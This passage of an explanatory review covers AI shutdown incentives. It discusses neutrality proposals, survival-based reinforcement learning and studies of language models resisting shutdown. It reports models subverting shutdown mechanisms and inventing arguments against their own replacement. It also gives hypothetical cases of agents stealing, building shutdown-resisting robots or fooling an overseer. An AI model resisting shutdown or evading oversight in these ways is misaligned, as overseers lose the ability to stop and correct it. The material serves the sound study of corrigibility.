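The reply works for an ideal agent, but it relies heavily on the difference between a tiny probability and zero. Under the theory, the agent should never resist if resisting leaves a one-in-a-million chance of shutdown, but should choose at random if resisting leaves no chance at all. A neural network may not follow such a sharp boundary. It could treat a nearly certain outcome like the certain ones in its DReST training, where it learned to choose at random. The sample prompts that Cullen and colleagues give for uncertain run lengths use probabilities between 25% and 75%, so they don't test behavior near the boundary.

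### What neutrality costs

Longer runs are often worth having. Thorstad illustrates this with a grid in which a run lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button. An ordinary agent learns to press the button and collect both coins, whereas a DReST agent presses it only half the time. If the short run yields 2 coins and the long run 4, the DReST agent collects 3 on average instead of 4. If the long run yields 1,000, the agent averages 501. The number of coins lost has no upper limit, but with two possible run lengths the agent never loses more than half of what it could have collected.

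Thorstad compares the agent's reasoning to an argument for not paying taxes. Either you will go to jail or you won't, and in both cases you would rather have kept the money, so you shouldn't pay. This is a bad argument because paying makes jail less likely. Similarly, a neutral agent reasons that at every run length it will do better if it gives up nothing for a longer run, and ignores that giving something up makes a longer run more likely.

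Thornley discusses a similar case, in which a shady character asks for $10 to protect your car. Refusing is a mistake there because you would rather pay and have an intact windshield than keep your $10 and have a broken one. A POST agent does not prefer paying and getting a long run to not paying and getting a short one, so Thornley denies that its reasoning is mistaken. This answers the charge of irrationality, but the user may well prefer the long run, in which case the agent's lack of preference makes it less useful to them.

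Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure of usefulness leaves this loss out. Thornley replies that deployed agents will face uncertain run lengths, where they can still make long-term investments without choosing lengths at random. This removes the loss caused by choosing at random, but the agent will still turn down option B in the example above, so its user gets 0.2 fewer coins on average.

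The loss can be much larger when an action makes shutdown more likely. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn $1 for its user by working or $2 by stealing. If it is still running at the next step, it earns a further $100. The chance of shutdown before then is 1% if it works and 99% if it steals, so the expected total is $100 for working and $3 for stealing. The neutral agent still steals, because stealing earns a dollar more whether or not the agent is shut down.

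The threat of being stopped therefore doesn't deter a neutral agent. In the earlier example of an overseer who catches one act of misconduct in ten, an ordinary agent declined to misbehave because it had too much future reward to lose, but a neutral agent would misbehave at every opportunity. However, it wouldn't give up anything to hide its misconduct or weaken the monitoring, so the overseer should find the problem sooner.

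Thornley relies on this openness. He argues that people can shut the agent down, retrain it to dislike stealing, and repeat this until they are satisfied with its behavior. This works if the early mistakes are small and reversible. If a single theft or accident could do lasting damage, the developers also need to train good conduct directly before deployment, because the agent's interest in staying on won't make it behave well.

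Thorstad calls the lost performance a safety tax, and argues that developers should decide whether to accept it by finding out how likely ordinary agents are to resist shutdown. Some of the loss is avoidable, because an operator who sees that a longer run would be valuable can extend it without any effort from the agent. The loss is hardest to avoid when only the agent can see what more time would achieve.

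### When the length of a run is evidence

A neutral agent ignores how likely each run length is, but it still considers what a given length would imply about its situation. This brings back the "managing the news" problem that Soares and colleagues found in utility indifference.

In Thornley's version, an agent earns $2 and then may or may not reach another step. A coin toss decides whether that step is worth $3 or nothing. If it is worth $3, people will probably shut the agent down before it collects the money. The agent can build a robot in advance that resists shutdown only when the step is worth $3. The table shows the robot's effect on long runs, meaning those that reach the extra step.

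| Choice | Chance of a long run worth $2 | Chance of a long run worth $5 | Average value of a long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't build the robot | 50% | 10% | $2.50 |
| Build the robot | 50% | 40% | $3.33 |

If building the robot is free, short runs are worth $2 whether or not the agent builds it, and long runs are worth more on average if it does, so the neutral agent builds it. If building it costs $1, the values fall to $1 for short runs and $2.33 for long ones, and the agent doesn't build it. Thornley expects that such arrangements will usually cost something. He adds that a neutral agent would choose the cheapest method, which would probably not include hiding what it was doing, so people could notice and step in.

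A related problem arises when surviving an attempt to resist would show the agent that it is powerful. Suppose allowing shutdown yields 1 paperclip in a short run and 3 in a long one, while resisting yields 0 in a short run and 10 in a long one. The agent expects 10 because a long run after resisting would be evidence that it can make more paperclips than it thought. Resisting is no longer worse at every length, so the basic neutrality condition doesn't rule it out. If both lengths get equal weight, the stronger condition favors resisting, because its total is 10 and the total for allowing shutdown is 4.

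Thornley replies that surviving after a feeble attempt would be even better evidence of power, so the agent would prefer to resist with very few resources and would almost certainly fail. In his example, the feeble attempt raises the chance of a long run only from 10% to 10.01%. He also expects this effect to shrink as the agent learns how powerful it is. These replies are plausible, but they depend on the situation, so neutrality doesn't rule out resistance as completely as the choice between A and B suggests.

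### Successors and changed preferences

An agent might build other agents to help with its work, and those agents might resist shutdown. Thornley argues that the easiest way for an agent to make a capable helper is to copy itself, and a copy of a neutral agent is also neutral. To make a capable helper that isn't neutral, the agent would probably have to set up a training process, and would then itself have difficulty getting the helper to do what it wants.

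This makes the problem less likely, but a neutral agent has no reason to value neutrality in its helpers. If a non-neutral helper would make more paperclips at every run length, the agent would prefer to build it. Helpers can also lack neutrality without special training, as every agent with an ordinary reward did in the grid experiments by Cullen and colleagues.

The agent might also change its own preferences. Neutral agents violate a standard consistency condition for choices under uncertainty, so they can be exploited in some ways and could have a reason to change those preferences. Thornley thinks such changes would be difficult and take significant resources, and that a neutral agent would again use the method that takes the fewest resources and make no effort to hide it. Developers would still have to watch for agents that retrain themselves or build new agents, which he considers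 easier than watching for every possible way of resisting shutdown.

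## What trained systems do when their actions affect how long they run

Utility indifference and neutrality change how an agent values being stopped, but most trained agents are not designed with either. They learn from runs that end at different times. Whether they learn to prolong those runs depends on what training rewards and which actions they can take.

### How training reinforces longer runs

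Many algorithms, including PPO and REINFORCE, improve a policy by following a policy gradient, the direction in which a small change to the policy's parameters raises the expected reward fastest. Ribera Borrell and colleagues derive this gradient for runs whose stopping time depends on the policy:

gradient = E[sum over all steps of the run of ∇ log π(a|s) × Q(s, a)]

Here π(a|s) is the policy's probability of taking action a in state s, and ∇ log π(a|s) is the change in the parameters that makes this action more likely. Q(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s through the end of the run. Training therefore makes actions more likely when their Q is high relative to the alternatives.

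Ribera Borrell and colleagues show that there is no extra term for the policy's effect on when runs end. Q already includes this effect, because an action that prolongs a rewarding run leads to more reward.

Suppose a robot earns 1 point per step without discounting and has two equally rewarding ways of cleaning, one with a 1% chance of termination per step and the other with a 2% chance. If it chooses between them at random, the average chance is 1.5%, so it can expect to earn 1/0.015, or 66.7, points before termination. The expected total after choosing a given method for the next step, Q, is 1 + 0.99 × 66.7 = 67.0 for the first method and 66.3 for the second. Training therefore makes the robot more likely to choose the first, even if it has no concept of a switch, an overseer or being off.

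The gradient can also be split into the expected number of steps and an average over the states the agent visits. In the example, the robot's expected run is 66.7 steps, and the two methods differ by 0.67 in Q at each step. The gradient towards the safer method is proportional to the product of these numbers, 44.4, which equals 0.01 × 66.7² and so contains the same V² as the value of a permanent cut in the hazard.

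Textbook formulas for the gradient often omit the expected number of steps in a run. This doesn't change the gradient's direction, but it makes the size of the updates depend on the current run length. In one experiment by Ribera Borrell and colleagues, a car had to climb a hill, and its runs shortened from about 10,000 steps to about 100 during training. The agent learned significantly faster with the full formula in that experiment, and about twice as fast in a molecular simulation. In all of these experiments, the agent received a penalty at every step, so it learned to end its runs sooner. The same formula implies that agents also learn to prolong rewarding runs, but these experiments didn't test that.

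The sign of the reward can affect performance so much that an agent's success doesn't show whether it has learned anything else. The documentation of imitation, a software library for training agents from demonstrations or human feedback, warns about this. In the standard task CartPole, a run ends when a pole falls off balance, so an agent can solve the task by learning only that every step earns a positive reward. In MountainCar, a run ends when a car reaches the top of a hill, so an agent can solve it by learning only that every step earns a negative reward.

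By default, the library blocks training on runs of varying length for several algorithms. Its developers cite a finding by Kostrikov and colleagues (2021) that one algorithm reached a third of expert performance without seeing any expert demonstrations. They want to compare algorithms fairly, but the problem also affects what we can conclude about survival. An agent whose runs get longer during training may have learned the task, or only how to keep the run going.

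### Using the survival incentive to teach good conduct

Some researchers create a survival incentive on purpose. In a 2022 model by Tennenholtz and colleagues, an overseer becomes more likely to end a run as the agent's bad behavior accumulates. They tested it in a driving game in which a car earns reward for overtaking on an endless five-lane road. In the first experiment, the passenger dislikes the coins on the road, but the agent can learn this only from when its runs end.

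In the second experiment, five people marked the points in recorded drives where continual discomfort would make them end the ride. The researchers trained a model on 512 of these stops and used it as the passenger. The table gives the reward from driving, averaged over five training runs.

| Training method | Passenger dislikes coins | Passenger modelled on people |
|---|---|---|
| Takes no account of stops | 5.3 | 4.9 |
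| Subtracts a fixed penalty at each stop | 5.9 | 7.4 |
| Estimates the costs and the hazard | 8.7 | 8.3 |
| Estimates the costs but doesn't discount by the hazard | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The method in the third row trains three neural networks to estimate the passenger's hidden costs and uses the estimated chance of continuing, 1 − h, as its discount factor. An agent that accounted for its own hazard therefore drove more successfully. A variant that also subtracted the estimated costs from the reward at every step reached 11.8 with the passenger modelled on people, but only 6.0 with the other passenger.

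Tennenholtz and colleagues say that avoiding termination and maximising reward are aligned, because an agent that survives longer can collect more of it. Their scores measure driving reward, so they are only indirect evidence that the passengers were more comfortable.

Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, create the incentive without an overseer. They measure how far the agent exceeds certain limits at each step and convert the total violation c into a hazard:

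1 − h = e^(−λc)

With λ = 0.2, a violation of 0.05 gives a hazard h of about 1%, and a violation of 1 gives 18%. The algorithm multiplies both the current reward and the discount factor by 1 − h. In one version the simulation continues, so the "stop" exists only in the calculation of the agent's reward.

They used this version to teach simulated human bodies to walk with little effort, with limits on walking speed, the force of the feet on the ground, joint load and muscle use. The reward at each step was 1 minus the effort. The 1 matters because, as Milosevic and colleagues prove, adding a constant κ to every reward adds κ times a discounted probability of survival to the objective. In the earlier example, subtracting a constant had the opposite effect and led a robot to switch itself off.

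The most complex body had 90 muscles. With the survival-based method, its movements stayed within the normal human range for at best 62.9% of the walking cycle, compared with 64.6% for a specialised method that keeps adjusting its reward during training. The survival-based method took 21 million steps to reach its best result, and the specialised one took 90 million. Each figure is an average of only three training runs, so the small difference in quality means little.

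A high hazard discourages a violation but doesn't forbid it, and the agent can lose no more than its future reward. Suppose 1% of runs contain a violation of 1,000 and the rest contain none, so about 99% of runs survive. If the violation were 1,000,000, the survival rate would be the same, but the average violation per run would rise from 10 to 10,000. In one benchmark task with a limit on total cost, a survival-based agent either exceeded the limit or earned very little reward, depending on λ.

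### Why these agents don't hide their mistakes

In these experiments, the agent could lower its hazard only by behaving well, not by blocking a stop or hiding what would cause one. The researchers calculated the hazard from the actual state and action, which the agent couldn't misreport, and gave it no action that disabled the calculation. The results show that a survival incentive can teach good conduct under these conditions, but not which method an agent would choose if all three were available.

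The passenger modelled on people is a partial exception. A model trained on 512 stops may miss uncomfortable driving unlike its examples. The agent could then learn manoeuvres that people would dislike but the model doesn't detect, and the reported scores wouldn't show this.

Such an agent could deceive its operator without intending to. In the example with two cleaning methods, the one with the lower hazard may clean better, or it may leave the dirt where the operator doesn't look. Training reinforces it equally either way, because Q depends on how long the run lasts, not on why. A designer who wants to use stops to teach good conduct therefore has to check the agent's work in a way that doesn't affect the hazard.

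### Agents that stop when a budget runs out

*Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies agents whose rewards also determine whether they can continue. Each gain adds to a budget and each loss reduces it, and the run ends if the budget reaches zero. The paper calculates the best policy for such an agent instead of training one.

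In the main example, the budget is a user's satisfaction with an AI assistant, and the user ends the conversation when it runs out. The assistant has a budget of 10 and three possible actions.

| Action | Change in satisfaction | Average change | Average reward to the assistant | Chance of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | +1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Give a moderate answer | +10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 | 90% |
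| Give an extremely detailed answer | +10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 | 95% |

The fourth column is higher than the third because the assistant can't lose more than the 10 points it has, which economists call limited liability. If only one round remains, the assistant does best by giving the extremely detailed answer, although a moderate one would be better for the user on average.

With many rounds left, the 5% chance of losing the rest of the conversation outweighs the immediate gain. The assistant then asks for more detail, which is safe but brings the user little, and builds up its budget slowly. Once the budget is large enough, it gives the moderate answer. In the policies that Jarne Ornia and colleagues calculated, the assistant still makes the risky choice with a horizon of 100 rounds, but no longer does with 200.

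A controllable hazard can therefore make an agent too cautious or too reckless, depending on how much time remains. The survival incentive favors caution, while the end-of-horizon incentive favors risk because stopping spares the agent part of the loss. A larger penalty doesn't help, because with a budget of 10, an outcome of −10,000 is no worse for the assistant than one of −100. The designer would have to make the safe action more rewarding instead, which works only if some available action can't lead to the bad outcome.

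The calculations assume the agent knows every probability and plans perfectly. Real assistants do neither, so the results indicate what training might favor rather than what current systems do.

### Shutdown with a task unfinished

The behavior of language models is harder to interpret than that of these agents. A model may try to keep running because training rewarded it for finishing tasks, because its training text describes people and machines that do so, or because it misinterprets its instructions.

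*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) gave thirteen models a simple task and a shutdown mechanism that would prevent them from finishing it. In more than 100,000 trials, several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes actively subverted the mechanism. Rates differed substantially between models, and the highest was 97% even with an explicit instruction not to interfere.

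The instruction's strength, clarity and position all affected the results. Models were less likely to obey it when it was in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. This surprised the researchers, and it is a problem for developers who rely on the system prompt to set safety rules.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* offers another explanation for such results. The company's interpretability team rebuilt an earlier version of the experiment by Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI. A model works through maths problems and must submit all its answers at the end. The third problem comes with a warning that asking for the next one will shut the machine down. The model can comply only by asking for it, which leaves the task unfinished. The table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Pro complied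 immediately in 1,000 runs of each condition.

| Condition | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Instructions don't mention shutdown | 7% |
| Instructions tell the model to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Instructions put shutdown above every other instruction | 100% |
| Same priority, but the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |

Outside the 7% of runs in which the model complied, the team counted every action as non-compliance, including sabotage, saving results and submitting answers early. The clearest instructions also removed all resistance from OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in 500 samples. The true failure rate could still be slightly above zero, since a rate of 0.3% would produce no failures in 1,000 runs about one time in twenty.

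The researchers conclude that the models resisted because it was unclear to them which instruction took priority. In 33% of the non-compliant runs without advance instructions, Gemini's written reasoning included speculation that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. Telling the model in advance to allow a shutdown left fewer failures, and 89% of those included this speculation. Palisade had also tried clearer instructions without eliminating resistance, and Google DeepMind's team found Palisade's wording less effective in its own version of the experiment too.

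In another test, the shutdown request came only after the models had submitted their answers, and all three complied every time. Together with the threat of replacement, this is good evidence that the models didn't highly value running for its own sake.

An agent can have an incentive to survive without valuing survival itself. If it cares only about finishing its maths problems, it loses something only if it stops before they are done. In the formula γhV, V is zero once there is no reward left to earn. We would therefore expect full compliance after the task whether noncompliance during it was caused by unclear instructions or an incentive to finish.

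A reader of the post similarly objected that a model may recognise that avoiding shutdown helps with its task but give more weight to a clear instruction. One of the researchers replied that reasoning about a single assigned task is enough to explain the results, so they are no evidence that training gave the models a general tendency to preserve themselves. The two positions are compatible, and the experiment supports the view that, at least in these models, the task creates an incentive to avoid shutdown that clear instructions can outweigh. It doesn't show what would happen if the task were more valuable or the instructions didn't anticipate the conflict.

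### Newer models in ordinary work

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, tested seven more recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Fable 5 and xAI's Grok 4.6. The researchers include Thornley, who proposed neutrality about run length. They inserted a request to stop into recordings of programming work and observed how each model responded. The recordings came from two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' conversations. They used six kinds of request and ten positions in each recording, for a total of 63,000 tests.

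A model that receives such a request in the middle of its work may reasonably suspect an attack, so the researchers let it check a digital signature showing that the request came from its operator. They also ran one set of tests without a signature and another with false requests planted in the files the models read. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2.

| Model | Didn't comply, with signature check | Didn't comply, without check | Stopped for a planted request |
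|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Fable 5 is the clearest case of a model whose apparent resistance to stopping depends on whether it can verify the request. When it had no way to check, it continued in 23% of tests and almost never stopped for a planted request. When it could check, it always complied on this benchmark. Sensible caution can therefore be mistaken for a survival incentive if a test doesn't let the model verify the request.

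Suspicion doesn't explain all the failures to comply. In the SWE-chat conversations, models failed to comply in 1.4% of tests, and 61% of those failures came after the model had confirmed the signature. Some models said they wanted to finish their work first. The scoring is somewhat strict, since in almost a fifth of the SWE-chat failures the model agreed to stop but chose the action for postponing.

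The recordings don't show a consistent increase in resistance near the end of the work. We might expect one if the desire to finish were the main cause, just as the earlier robot's survival incentive grew as it approached its bonus for completing the job. On SWE-bench, failures rose from 0.3% at the start of the recordings to 1.2% at the end. On Terminal-Bench they peaked at 4.5% around the middle and fell to 1.9%, and on SWE-chat they hardly changed. Position in a recording is only a rough measure of how much work remains.

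One type of request told the model that it had used 95% of its token budget, the amount of text it may process, and had to stop at once. Kimi K3 took this as a reason to apply its fix quickly, before the budget ran out. This looks more like a reaction to knowing the run was about to end than an attempt to postpone the end.

The models in this test could only respond to a request, and the researchers blocked any commands the models issued. Biyani and colleagues point out that a model that manipulated its operator into never making the request would score as fully compliant.

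*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) placed ten models in seven simulated workplaces, each with an official procedure and a shortcut that most versions of the task forbade. In one task, a cost control is about to end a training run. In another, the agent has to submit its analyses before the machine it works on is decommissioned. The agent can request an extension in both tasks, which gives it a legitimate way to affect the stopping time.

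Across all tasks, models took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of these cases. Their rate was about 17%, compared with about 2% for the other eight models. These figures include tasks with no shutdown, so they are not rates of shutdown resistance.

The researchers also changed one condition at a time. When they blocked the official procedure, so that only the shortcut could complete the task, use of the shortcut rose by 15.7 percentage points. Telling the model that success was critical had no comparable effect. As in the Google DeepMind study, the conflict between the task and the rules mattered more than any description of the stakes.

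### When the stop depends on the agent's own choices

In a few studies, a language model's actions affect whether it is terminated. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) includes a case study in which an agent manages a company's financial data and annual reports, and the company will dismiss it after consecutive losses. The paper reports that models that work properly under normal conditions may take risky actions under this pressure. The case resembles the budget model because poor results lead to termination. But stories about managers dismissed after heavy losses are also familiar, so the model may be continuing such a story as much as responding to the incentive.

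*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) describes a simulated world in which agents are told to fetch treasure from the far side of a lethal zone. The risk of death made them less likely to carry out the instruction, and some hesitated at the edge. The researchers interpret this as a survival instinct. However, an agent that dies can't deliver the treasure, so caution may also help complete the task. A clearer test would expose agents to a risk of death that didn't affect whether they could complete the task.

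Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, look for inconsistency instead. They asked 23 models to decide whether a new system should replace an old one, with the model playing the old system in one version and the new one in the other. Both versions gave the same facts, so the decision should have been the same, but most models' decisions changed with their role in more than 40% of cases. When playing the old system, they invented drawbacks to switching that they dismissed when playing the new one.

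The bias was weaker when the models reasoned for longer or when the scenario presented the successor as a continuation of the model itself. A model can't pass this test simply by denying that it wants to survive. But the test measures which side the model argues for, not whether it would give anything up to influence whether it is actually stopped. A model that argues for whichever role it is given could produce a similar result.

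### A small hazard is a different test

In most of the shutdown experiments, a model faces an almost certain stop with its task unfinished, whereas the theory of random stopping concerns a small chance of being stopped at every step. The table shows how much an agent would gain from removing that chance if it had 50 steps left in a task worth 100 points if finished and nothing otherwise.

| Hazard per step | Chance of finishing | Gain from removing the hazard |
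|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 100 |
| 1% | 60.5% | 39.5 |
| 0.1% | 95.1% | 4.9 |
| 0.01% | 99.5% | 0.5 |

The shutdown experiments correspond to the first row, where the agent has the most to gain. A model that resists there may not be willing to give up even one point in the last row. Conversely, a model may obey every explicit request to stop and still make small sacrifices to avoid receiving one, because nobody has told it not to. The clear instructions that worked for Google DeepMind's team settle a conflict between two commands, but with a random timer the model may never receive a command it could disobey.

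Training could produce this kind of behavior without any visible resistance. In the first example, the two cleaning methods differed by only 1% in expected reward, but repeated training would still favor the one with the lower hazard. Someone watching a single run would see a robot cleaning in one of two permitted ways.

None of the language-model studies in this section varies the probability that a model is stopped to measure how much it will give up to lower that probability, and possibly no published study does. The written choices that Cullen and colleagues used to test DReST come closest, but their sample prompts use probabilities far above the hazards a designer would choose for a long run.

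A direct test could give an agent a long task and set its termination hazard at 0%, 0.1%, 1% or 10% per step. The agent could use some of its time on an action that lowers the hazard, and the instructions would clearly permit this. If the agent has a survival incentive, it should choose the action more often when the hazard is higher or more work remains. In a control condition where the action doesn't affect the hazard, neither factor should make the agent choose it more often. Another version could let the agent lower the hazard either by improving its work or by changing what the overseer sees, a choice that the driving and walking experiments did not offer.
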